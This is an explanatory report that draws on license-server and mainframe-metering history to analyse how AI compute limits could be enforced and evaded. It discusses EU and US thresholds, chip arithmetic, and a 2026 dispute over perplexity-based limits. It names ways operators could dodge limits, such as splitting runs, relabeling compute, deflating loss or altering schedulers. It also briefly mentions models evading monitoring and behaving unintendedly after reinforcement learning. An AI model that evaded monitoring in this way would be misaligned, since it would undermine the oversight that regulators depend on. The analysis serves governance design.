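# What Software License Servers and Usage Metering Teach About Enforcing AI Compute Limits

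## License servers, usage meters and compute limits

A license server is a program that grants or refuses permission to run other software and counts the copies in use. Makers of expensive technical software, such as programs for designing chips or simulating car crashes, have relied on license servers since the late 1980s. The vendor decides how many copies may run, but the customer usually runs the license server on its own computer. Mainframe vendors have a related arrangement in which they charge by use, as measured by a meter that the customer runs.

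A compute limit is a ceiling on how much computing a data-center operator or its customer may use, at one time or in total. A regulator or the parties to an agreement would set the limit, but the operator, meaning whoever owns or runs the machines, would probably have the hardware on which it must be enforced. For almost forty years, software vendors have had to enforce license limits on machines that their customers control, and their record gives some basis for predicting how well compute limits would work.

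### Node-locked, floating and metered licenses

Take a company with 300 engineers who all use the same simulation program now and then, but rarely more than 50 at once.

A node-locked license works on only one machine. Andersen's *Licensing The Future With FLEXlm*, an article for customers of the software company BASIS International, contrasts node locking with the older dongle, a small device that plugged into the printer port and held a code the program checked for. Customers disliked dongles, partly because using several protected programs meant having a chain of them on the back of the computer. A node-locked program instead checks for a piece of hardware already inside the machine. The company in the example would need 300 node-locked licenses, one for each engineer's computer, and most would be unused at any given moment.

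Floating licenses, also known as counted or concurrent licenses, fix this. The company buys 50 and puts them in a pool on a license server. Any of the 300 engineers can start the program from any machine on the network. Each start takes one license out of the pool, and closing the program puts it back. Under strict enforcement, a 51st engineer can't start the program and has to wait. Andersen also describes a setting that lets the extra user in, displays a notice that the company has exceeded its limit, and records the exception so that the company can buy more licenses later.

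Metered licenses count use over time. All 300 engineers may run the program at once, and at the end of the month the vendor bills for, say, 6,000 hours. In a prepaid variant, the company buys the 6,000 hours in advance and draws down the balance. GLOBEtrotter Software's *FLEXlm(tm) (FLEXible License Manager)*, a product listing from the company behind the best-known license server, lists "metered" and "consumptive" policies alongside concurrent and per-host licenses. Some rules on AI compute likewise restrict how much runs at once, as a floating license does, while others track how much has run in total, as a metered license does.

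### The parts of a FlexNet license server

That license server is FlexNet Publisher, which many administrators still call by its old name, FLEXlm. It has few parts, and different parties control them. The table is based on *License Server*, documentation from Revenera, the product's current owner. Revenera uses "publisher" to mean the vendor of the licensed program.

| Part | What it does | Who makes it | Who has control of it |
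|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The licensed program; requests a license when it starts | Publisher | Customer installs and runs it |
| License server manager (lmgrd or lmadmin) | Takes the first contact from the application and passes it on | Revenera | Customer starts and stops it |
| Vendor daemon | Background program that handles one publisher's licenses | Publisher | Customer runs it; publisher fixes its behavior |
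| License file | States what the customer may run | Publisher | Customer stores it; publisher's keys protect its contents |
| Options file | Divides licenses among users or groups | Customer | Customer |
| Debug log and report log | Record what the license server did | License server software | Customer keeps them |

The application sends its request to the license server manager, which passes the connection to the right vendor daemon. The daemon then grants or refuses the request. A company that uses programs from several publishers runs one vendor daemon for each publisher.

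Everything in the table sits on the customer's hardware. The publisher has influence only through the check inside the application, the daemon, and the keys in the license file, all of which it built before delivery. Andersen describes that file as plain text that the user can open, with encrypted keys that determine how the software behaves. The customer controls everything else and can switch the license server off.

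A customer can use the options file to tighten the publisher's limit, for instance by reserving 20 of its 50 licenses for one project team, but not to raise it. More importantly, the customer also uses this file to turn on the optional report log, which feeds Revenera's usage-analysis product. The record needed to reconstruct who used what therefore exists only if the customer chooses to create it.

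License servers are also weak at keeping records. According to Revenera's *License Server Manager "lmgrd"*, neither the manager nor the vendor daemon retains any information across a restart. Revenera presents this as an advantage, since the license server always starts in a known state and has no client database to corrupt. The design is reasonable for counting simultaneous users, because the current count does not depend on past use. But a restart would erase a running total. Publishers who want a lasting record have to add their own storage, using hooks the software provides.

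### Where FlexNet came from

Work on FLEXlm began in February 1988, according to a developer's blog quoted in JTB World's *FLEXlm is now 20 years old* (2008). The evidence favors GLOBEtrotter Software as the sole developer, though some histories credit it jointly with Highland Software. Hosain (1994), in *FLEXlm book reference wanted*, a message on a mailing list for system administrators, corrected another poster who thought that Highland had just sold the program to GLOBEtrotter. Hosain said that GLOBEtrotter wrote FLEXlm and sold Highland the exclusive marketing rights, then recovered them in 1994 through a legal settlement. That would explain the confusion, since customers had bought the product from Highland for years. *What is FlexLM?*, a history by the present owner, Revenera, also names only GLOBEtrotter as the developer.

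Macrovision, a copy-protection company, bought GLOBEtrotter in 2000. In February 2008 it agreed to sell its software unit to an affiliate of the investment firm Thoma Cressey Bravo for about $200 million. The unit became Acresso Software, then Flexera Software in 2009. In 2020 Flexera gave the name Revenera to the division that sells FlexNet. Revenera's timeline dates the renaming of FlexLM to FlexNet Publisher to 2009, which is too late, because a Macrovision licensing guide already lists FLEXnet Publisher among Macrovision's trademarks.

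The program spread with Unix workstations. An early manual from Globetrotter Software reported that more than 500 Unix software vendors used it, and a later one, *Welcome to FLEXlm*, reported more than 2,000 vendors. Both figures come from the seller, but other evidence of the program's use is easy to find. Andersen lists Apple, IBM, Ford, Sony and Motorola as users. The big chip-design vendors, including Synopsys and Cadence, adopted it, as did makers of mechanical-engineering software. By 2005 an atmospheric-science server at the University of Washington held a copy of Globetrotter's manual alongside the numerical program MATLAB. Many of the organizations that run large computing clusters have therefore used license servers for decades.

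### How to measure AI computing

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of these operations, and people describe a training run by the total. They describe a chip by its speed, in operations per second. Writers use "FLOPs" for both the total and the speed, so the two are easy to confuse.

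Data centers account for compute in accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H200, and an accelerator-hour is one such chip allocated for one hour, busy or not. Converting operations to accelerator-hours requires an assumption about what fraction of its peak speed the chip achieves. An H200 can perform roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, a fairly ordinary figure, then 10^25 operations take about seven million accelerator-hours.

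Two kinds of software allocate those hours. A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, sets which jobs run on which machines in a cluster, and when. Above it, a cloud provider uses a control plane to open accounts, assign machines to customers and take them back. Both routinely produce records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms for governing AI hardware, rates cloud providers' billing data as usable for monitoring today, because providers already log chip-hours and the types of accelerator they allocate. However, each provider has records of only its own customers, and a company's use of its own chips produces no cloud billing data.

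### Compute rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer then faces more scrutiny and takes on extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can move the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds. None of these rules stops a developer from training with 10^26 operations or more.

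The United States regulates the chips, which for years left a large gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time abroad on chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it.

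A new rule narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an export license (a government permit, not a software license) for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to a data center that starts serving such customers after it gets its chips. Data centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks run, are exempt.

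The threshold for what counts as significant is a measure of capacity. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives it as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" at a single data center, or across several linked to work as one. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Running continuously at 40 percent of peak, they would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The American threshold thus resembles a floating license, since it concerns the capacity available at one time, while the European one resembles a meter reading.

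Other American limits apply to sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China. The applicant has to list remote users with ties to China or seven other places, and the recipient has to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The cap limits how many chips are delivered but not how many hours they run.

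Private companies set limits of this sort too. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to meet a 51 percent threshold for revenue from outside China. Nvidia is in almost the same position as a software vendor, because it is restricting what customers do with machines they have already paid for. The difference is that the measured quantity is revenue, and the evidence would presumably come from the customer's books.

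None of these rules appears to require a meter that runs continuously on the operator's machines, or a cap that stops computing at a set limit. The Bureau's summary of the November rule lists licenses, customer checks and some reporting. Ansari, whose survey predates that rule by seven months, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. An earlier American requirement to report large training runs and large clusters ended in January 2025, when a new administration revoked the October 2023 executive order that contained it.

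A regulator could not simply prescribe an existing meter. Nvidia's H100 chips count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built metering in the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough of the world's chips.

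### Who would control a compute limit

For some years, then, a running limit on AI compute would most likely have to rely on operator-side enforcement, in which software that the operator itself runs, such as its scheduler or control plane, applies the limit. This would closely resemble FlexNet. An entitlement, a signed record of what the operator may use, how much, until when and on which machines, would replace the license file. The scheduler would do the work of the license server manager and the vendor daemon. The operator would keep the logs, as FlexNet customers do now.

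The comparison is imperfect because a regulator has less technical control than a software vendor but more leverage. A vendor writes the program it wants to protect and can build in a check, so the program won't start if a customer removes the license server. A regulator writes neither the scheduler nor the training code, and a training job can run without anyone's permission. But the Bureau can threaten to cut off a data center's supply of future chips, while a vendor has little to rely on beyond contract and copyright law.

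Software vendors and compute regulators also use the count for different purposes. In Andersen's example, the license server admits a 51st engineer and records the excess, which makes commercial sense because the vendor can sell the customer more licenses the following month. Much of the tolerance in license servers exists for this reason. A regulator trying to keep a training run below some size has no later sale to make, and the model may already exist by the time the excess appears in a log.

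## Choosing what to count

Limiting computing requires choosing a unit to count it in, and an operator can still do any amount of what that unit leaves out. Software vendors have tried several units over the past half century, and their customers have found gaps in most of them.

### Units that software vendors have used

| Unit | What the vendor counts | What a customer can do without raising the count |
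|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | The full power of the machine, busy or idle | Run anything on that machine |
| Processor cores | Cores on which the program may run | Keep them busy day and night; switch to faster cores |
| Simultaneous users | Copies open at one moment | Run every copy around the clock |
| Tokens | Points that a job takes from a shared pool and returns when it ends | Run longer jobs; favor programs that cost few tokens for the work they do |
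| Peak load | The highest rate of use in a period | Fill the quiet hours |
| Total use | All use over a period | Get more work out of each hour; move work to a machine without a meter |

Counting simultaneous users works well when people operate the program, because they stop using it after work. If 50 engineers each use a floating license for eight hours on 21 working days, they run the program for 8,400 hours a month. Fifty automated scripts running nonstop on the same licenses would run it for 36,000 hours.

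Core counts have the same weakness, and the customer can also get more computing from the same number of cores by buying a machine with faster ones. IBM prices some mainframe products in processor value units, which can reduce this gain by assigning more units to a more powerful core.

Rated capacity is the hardest unit to get around. From 1970 to 1999, IBM charged mainframe customers for the machine's full capacity, even if they used only half of it. IBM had built the machine and knew its capacity, so it had almost nothing to measure. IBM says it later changed this because newer models did more work with fewer of IBM's capacity units, and because customers needed a way to manage their costs.

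### IBM's rolling four-hour average

IBM measures mainframe use in millions of service units (MSUs), which express how much processing a machine does per hour. A mainframe is usually divided into several logical partitions, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Since the change, the monthly charge for many products has depended on the busiest four hours of the month. IBM's *Sub-Capacity MLC Pricing* (2024) calls this an "average peak" and acknowledges that the phrase sounds contradictory.

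Each month, the customer runs IBM's reporting tool and sends in the result. According to IBM, the tool calculates each partition's average use over four hours, and does this for every hour. For each product, it then adds up the averages of the partitions where that product was active that hour. The highest total in the month sets the charge. IBM's *Advanced Workload License Charges (AWLC)* gives the example of a machine rated at 110 MSUs with two partitions, one of which peaks at 73. A customer that runs a product only in that partition pays for 73 MSUs.

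Suppose a company has one partition, which is quiet in the mornings and follows the same pattern every working day. A batch job, such as calculating interest on all accounts, uses 40 MSUs for two hours. The company can run it at 2 p.m. or at 10 p.m.

| Hour beginning | Use, job at 2 p.m. | Four-hour average | Use, job at 10 p.m. | Four-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 60 | – | 60 | – |
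| 1 p.m. | 80 | – | 80 | – |
| 2 p.m. | 120 | – | 80 | – |
| 3 p.m. | 120 | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 p.m. | 80 | **100** | 80 | **80** |
| 5 p.m. | 60 | 95 | 60 | 75 |
| 6 p.m. | 40 | 75 | 40 | 65 |
| 7 p.m. | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 8 p.m. | 20 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| 9 p.m. | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 p.m. | 20 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 11 p.m. | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 660 | | 660 | |

The machine does the same work either way, but the billed figure drops from 100 MSUs to 80. The bill would drop by somewhat less than a fifth, because IBM charges less for each additional MSU in the higher price tiers, according to *monthly license charge mlc explained*, a guide by the consultancy Mainframe Licensing Experts. The company could also run at 80 MSUs for all twelve hours and do 45 percent more work for no extra charge.

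IBM chose to charge for peak use, and customers legitimately arranged their work to keep their peaks low. According to Value-4IT's *IBM Z Solution Consumption License Charges (SCLC)*, a consultant's blog, mainframe users designed their whole environments around the charging unit. Anyone who bases a compute limit on peak load should expect AI operators to keep their peaks low too, which would be easy because a training run can continue all night.

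### zPrime and the cheaper processors

IBM also charged differently for different processors in the same mainframe. It announced two specialty processors, the zAAP in 2004 for Java and XML work and the zIIP in 2006 for certain database functions. The Register's *Neon updates zPrime mainframe accelerator* put their price at roughly a quarter of a general processor's. IBM also didn't apply its metered software charge to work that ran on them. It wanted to attract newer kinds of work to the mainframe.

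In June 2009, Neon Enterprise Software released zPrime, which moved ordinary work onto the specialty processors without requiring customers to change their applications. *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM* (Taft, 2011) reports that Neon advertised savings of 20 percent or more on annual mainframe hardware and software costs. Neon said a later version could move up to 90 percent of the transactions handled by CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software, and virtually all work on IBM's DB2 database.

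IBM had little technical recourse at first. The early versions relied on "exits", points where the mainframe's operating system hands control to outside code. The Register noted that IBM could not disable the exits without shutting down many other mainframe applications. By the time of the lawsuits, IBM was relying on warnings to customers, contract terms and copyright law.

Neon sued in December 2009, accusing IBM of unfair and anticompetitive conduct. According to *Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint* (Burt, 2010), the amended complaint listed at least nine occasions when IBM had warned customers against zPrime. Neon said that more than 50 customers had shown interest, and that Federal Express and Experian had dropped out because of IBM's threats. It argued that the specialty processors were essentially identical to the general ones, and that IBM's contracts did not limit what could run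 on them.

IBM countersued in January 2010. It compared zPrime to stealing cable television and said Neon was inducing customers to break their contracts. It also claimed that Neon had infringed its copyrights and violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. IBM argued that Neon was profiting from the billions of dollars IBM had invested in the mainframe.

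The court sided with IBM on the contracts. The ruling is known mainly through Neon's press release, which Taft quoted. According to the release, only work that IBM had expressly authorized could run on the specialty processors, and IBM's contracts prohibited software that enabled other work to run there. The parties settled on May 31, 2011, shortly before trial. Neon accepted a permanent injunction, withdrew zPrime and asked customers to destroy their copies. Vanderford (2011) reported in *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM* that Neon also had to give IBM the source code once customers had stopped using the product. Neither side paid the other. The settlement ended IBM's claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act before a jury could decide it. By August, Burt (2011) had reported in *Neon, TurboHercules, T3 Drop EU Complaints Against IBM* that Neon had withdrawn or would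 withdraw its complaint to European regulators.

zPrime moved work from the general processors, which IBM's meter counted, to processors that it didn't count. As far as the published accounts show, zPrime did not alter the meter itself. This suggests that evasion concentrates at the boundary between counted and uncounted use, especially where both can do the same work. Moving eligible work to the zIIP remains legal, and Mainframe Licensing Experts still advise customers to do it because that work doesn't add to the billed peak. IBM has since created more such boundaries. Its *Using the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool* (2024), a manual of more than 500 pages, has separate chapters on pricing for mobile work, cloud work and new applications.

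The pattern has limits. It describes customers who leave the meter running, and is little help in understanding someone who forges a license or hides a machine. IBM also won, in about two years, because its contracts reserved the cheap processors for work on an approved list. A compute rule that exempts some kinds of work would likewise need to count everything it doesn't explicitly exempt. Otherwise the regulator would have to argue about each new use after it has begun.

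### From operations to accelerator-hours

A cap on the number of AI chips running at once has the same gap as a floating license: it sets no limit on the total. To see how much this matters, convert a training run into accelerator-hours:

accelerator-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 292 days on 10,000 chips. A cap of 10,000 chips would slow this run but not prevent it, and in two years the same chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

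The run takes 94 million accelerator-hours at 30 percent utilization and 56 million at 50 percent. An operator that raised utilization from 40 to 50 percent would get a quarter more training out of a fixed allowance of accelerator-hours, much as the mainframe customer got more work out of a fixed peak.

Numerical precision makes a bigger difference. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and developers have learned to do much of their training with numbers of 8 bits or fewer. The choice of chip matters too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for reporting how AI companies use their compute, includes both Nvidia's GB200 and the older H100 in its example log. The table uses approximate peak speeds for each processor in a GB200 system and holds utilization at 40 percent throughout.

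| Chip and precision | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Accelerator-hours for 10^26 operations | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 million | 292 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 35 million | 146 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 28 million | 116 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5,000 | 14 million | 58 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10,000 | 7 million | 29 |

The tenfold range overstates what a developer would gain in practice, because some steps of training need higher precision and chips rarely reach the same utilization at their fastest settings as at slower ones. Still, a limit written as "10,000 chips" or "70 million accelerator-hours" would allow several times more computation as operators replaced their hardware.

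Whether lower precision helps an evader depends on the unit being counted. It allows more operations within a limit on accelerator-hours, but it doesn't help with a limit on total operations, since an 8-bit operation still counts as one. The American export rule's unit, total processing performance, adjusts for bit length. The GB200 processor scores about 40,000 at any of the three precisions, so an operator can't lower the score by changing format. About 300 GB200s would reach the rule's threshold for a data center, fewer than half the number of H200s needed.

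Dean and Larsen want companies to convert all their chips into "H100-equivalents" and publish the conversion ratios. This would solve most of the problem of new hardware, though one ratio can't fit every kind of work. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but considerably more memory, which makes it faster at generating text. A conversion based on peak speed would rate the two chips as equal, so an operator could assign its H200s to the jobs where they outperform their rating.

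### Splitting and relabeling the work

Suppose a rule stops any single training run at 10^26 operations. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then start another run from the finished model. After ten such runs, the model would have received 9 × 10^26 operations without any run reaching the limit. To prevent this, the limit-setter would have to count all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train the models it came from. That record would have to follow the model between runs, and perhaps between operators.

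The same thing can happen across sites. Three data centers with 700 H200s each would all stay below the American threshold if they were not linked. They would struggle to train one large model together, but they could run separate experiments or generate training data for a model elsewhere.

Relabeling is the closest parallel to zPrime. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job and sort the hours by purpose, separating work that makes AI more capable from work such as serving customers and safety research. In their example company, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway speedup of AI research by AI) by about a year.

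If a company with 100,000 chips faced that cap, it could use 15,000 of them for capabilities research. If it also passed off 5,000 research chips as customer service, its real research compute would rise by a third. Some of this could happen without a lie, because a model's answer to a customer is customer service when it's written but becomes training data if the company later trains on it. Dean and Larsen list the hours spent on these reused answers separately in the disclosure, at 2 percent of the total. They count misclassified capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without explicit deception. With extra auditing, they think the error could stay around 6 percent.

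Counting all accelerator-hours regardless of purpose would remove the boundary, as full-capacity pricing did for IBM. It would also limit hospitals and online shops that only use AI, which most people setting limits presumably don't want.

### Whether to limit compute or perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on perplexity instead of compute. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

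OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for common limits on training in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published the company's own losses. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

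Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

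*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute appealed to regulators because capabilities grew with the scale of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and scale required scarce chips and energy that regulators could track. The link between scale and capabilities has since weakened. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Anthropic figures reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would have allowed all of those models. Perplexity, by contrast, reflects gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through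 2025.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measurements and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, Faisal reported, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. So a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

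Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler versions. Honest comparisons also need care because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second is close to Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees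 were quick to say that such adjustments are easy.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. The zPrime problem would recur, with work moving from metered pretraining to unmetered reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that across 19 models with downloadable weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve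 the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies under a limit would have more reason to invest in whatever it left out.

Pachocki had acknowledged the gap outside pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none. Kaplan would rather track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. All of these are better measures of the danger than compute. But they require access to the model, which a data-center operator renting out chips usually lacks. The operator can count accelerator-hours without it. Adjusting a loss figure also costs almost nothing, while hiding compute is expensive, because anyone concealing 70 million H100-hours has to find 10,000 chips and keep them busy for most of a year.

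A compute limit would have to be lowered regularly to keep up with better algorithms. If developers halved the operations needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a ceiling of 10^26 operations would allow a capability that once took 8 × 10^26. Even a regime built on other measures would probably need to count compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company can break almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

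## Issuing a limit and tying it to a machine

After choosing a unit, a limit-setter has to record the limit in a form that the operator cannot alter or use on other machines. Software vendors have become fairly good at preventing alteration but have had far more trouble identifying machines.

### What a license file contains

This is an invented license file for a company that has bought 50 floating licenses for a crash simulator:

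```
SERVER calc01 001a7f3c92d4 27000
VENDOR acmed
FEATURE crashsim acmed 4.2 31-dec-2027 50 SIGN="9F3A..."
```

The layout follows Flexera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023), a manual for the people who run license servers.

| Field | Entry | Meaning | May the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | calc01 | Name of the license server's machine on the network | Yes |
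| Host ID | 001a7f3c92d4 | Identifies that machine, here by its network card | No |
| Port | 27000 | Channel on which the license server takes requests | Yes |
| Vendor daemon | acmed | The vendor's program that keeps the count | No |
| Feature | crashsim | The program, or part of a program, that may run | No |
| Version | 4.2 | The version that the license supports | No |
| Expiry | 31-dec-2027 | Last day of the license | No |
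| Count | 50 | Copies that may run at once | No |
| Signature | 9F3A... | Authenticates the entry | No |

Anyone can open the file in a text editor and change 50 to 500. But the signature depends on the rest of the entry, so the old signature would no longer match and the license server would refuse the entry. Revenera's support note *What could cause the encryption of the same license file* confirms that changing a single keyword produces a different signature.

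The host ID is on a separate line from the count, so a customer might try to pair the count with another machine's host ID line. To prevent this, the vendor includes the server's host ID when computing every feature's signature. Cadence's license file similarly limits the number of simultaneous users and works only on the server whose host ID it contains, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Cadence v. Yunjing* (2026).

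A compute entitlement could have nearly the same layout, with a type of chip in place of the feature, a number of chips or accelerator-hours in place of the count, and a list of chip identifiers in place of the host ID.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically related keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into its software. To issue a license, the vendor uses the private key and the text of the entry to compute a signature. The customer's copy of the software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If the keys are long enough, nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the private key issued the entry and that nobody has altered it since.

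The license server has to check separately that the machine presenting the entry is the one named in it, because the signature doesn't prove this. The server does so by requesting the machine's host ID and comparing it with the one in the file. The signature protects the host ID in the file, but the customer controls the computer that reports the other one.

A signature also does not prove that only one copy of the file exists. Flexera tells administrators they can move and copy the license file as needed, because the vendor daemon counts the licenses in use.

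An old entry also stays valid after the vendor issues a new one. FlexNet's SUPERSEDE keyword cancels earlier entries for the same feature, but only once the customer installs the file that contains it. This rarely matters to a vendor whose customers are buying more licenses, but it would matter a great deal for a compute limit that had to fall every year to keep up with better algorithms. An operator with a valid entitlement for 10,000 chips until 2030 would have little reason to install a new one for 8,000. The limit-setter could issue entitlements that expire after three months, but operators would then depend on renewals arriving on time.

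### How FlexNet's signatures changed

Early versions of FlexNet put a license key in each entry. Version 7.1 introduced the SIGN field, which holds a signature. Through version 8.0, the software required the signature but also allowed the license key, so that older programs could still read the entry. Version 8.1 made the license key obsolete.

The new field didn't guarantee a strong signature. A Revenera support page lists nine configurations vendors might be using. Some still produce the old license key, others use a "default" strength, and the two Revenera recommends use keys of 113, 163 or 239 bits. FlexNet's developers first called these longer signatures CRO, for "counterfeit-resistant option", and later renamed the scheme tamper-resistant licensing. As the names suggest, they were responding to forged licenses.

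The recommended signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography with fairly short keys. The best general attack on an n-bit key takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or roughly 10^17 steps for 113 bits, 3 × 10^24 for 163 bits and 10^36 for 239 bits. Researchers have solved the 113-bit problem with specialized hardware, so a vendor that chose 113-bit keys no longer has a safety margin.

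Revenera's *How do you setup lm_code.h and counted.lic* tells vendors using the default signature strength that they can't move only some customers to stronger signatures. They have to issue new licenses for every copy of the program. I expect that burden kept many vendors on the weaker settings for years.

Thales sells a competing license manager. Its *Secure Licensing with Sentinel RMS* describes signing with a 2,048-bit key unique to each vendor and numbering the signing keys. A compute entitlement would need a key number from the start, because the limit-setter will eventually have to replace its key.

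### How counterfeit keys became possible

A counterfeiter could forge licenses under FlexNet's older scheme without breaking any cryptography, because the software contained the secret numbers, called seeds, that the vendor used to issue them. It needed the seeds to check a license, which it did by computing the correct code itself and comparing it with the one in the file. Vendors disguised the seeds, but customers had a complete copy of the check and unlimited time to study it. Anyone who recovered the seeds could write a key generator, a program that produces valid licenses for any count and any host ID. If the vendor used the same seeds for all its customers, recovering them once compromised every license it had sold.

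Public-key signatures closed this gap, since the customer's copy contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The check still runs on the customer's machine, though. Someone can alter the program to skip the check, or replace the vendor's public key with another and sign licenses with the matching private key. The vendor's own private key can also leak. In each case the software treats an unlicensed user as a licensed one. *Synopsys, Inc v. AzurEngine Technologies, Inc et al* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, describes the effect of counterfeit keys in this way.

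A regulator could keep its private key on a well-guarded machine and make its entitlements practically impossible to forge. But the operator could still run an altered scheduler that accepted something other than a genuine entitlement.

### Network addresses and virtual machines

Every network card leaves the factory with a 48-bit address, which FlexNet accepts as a host ID on Windows, Linux and Mac computers. The address is convenient because almost every machine has one, but it is a poor choice for security because operating systems let administrators change it. Administrators sometimes have good reasons to do so, such as replacing a failed machine without reconfiguring the network.

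Even honest customers have trouble with these addresses. Flexera warns that a laptop may use its docking station's address and lose it when undocked. VPN software may create a virtual network card with a new address each time it starts.

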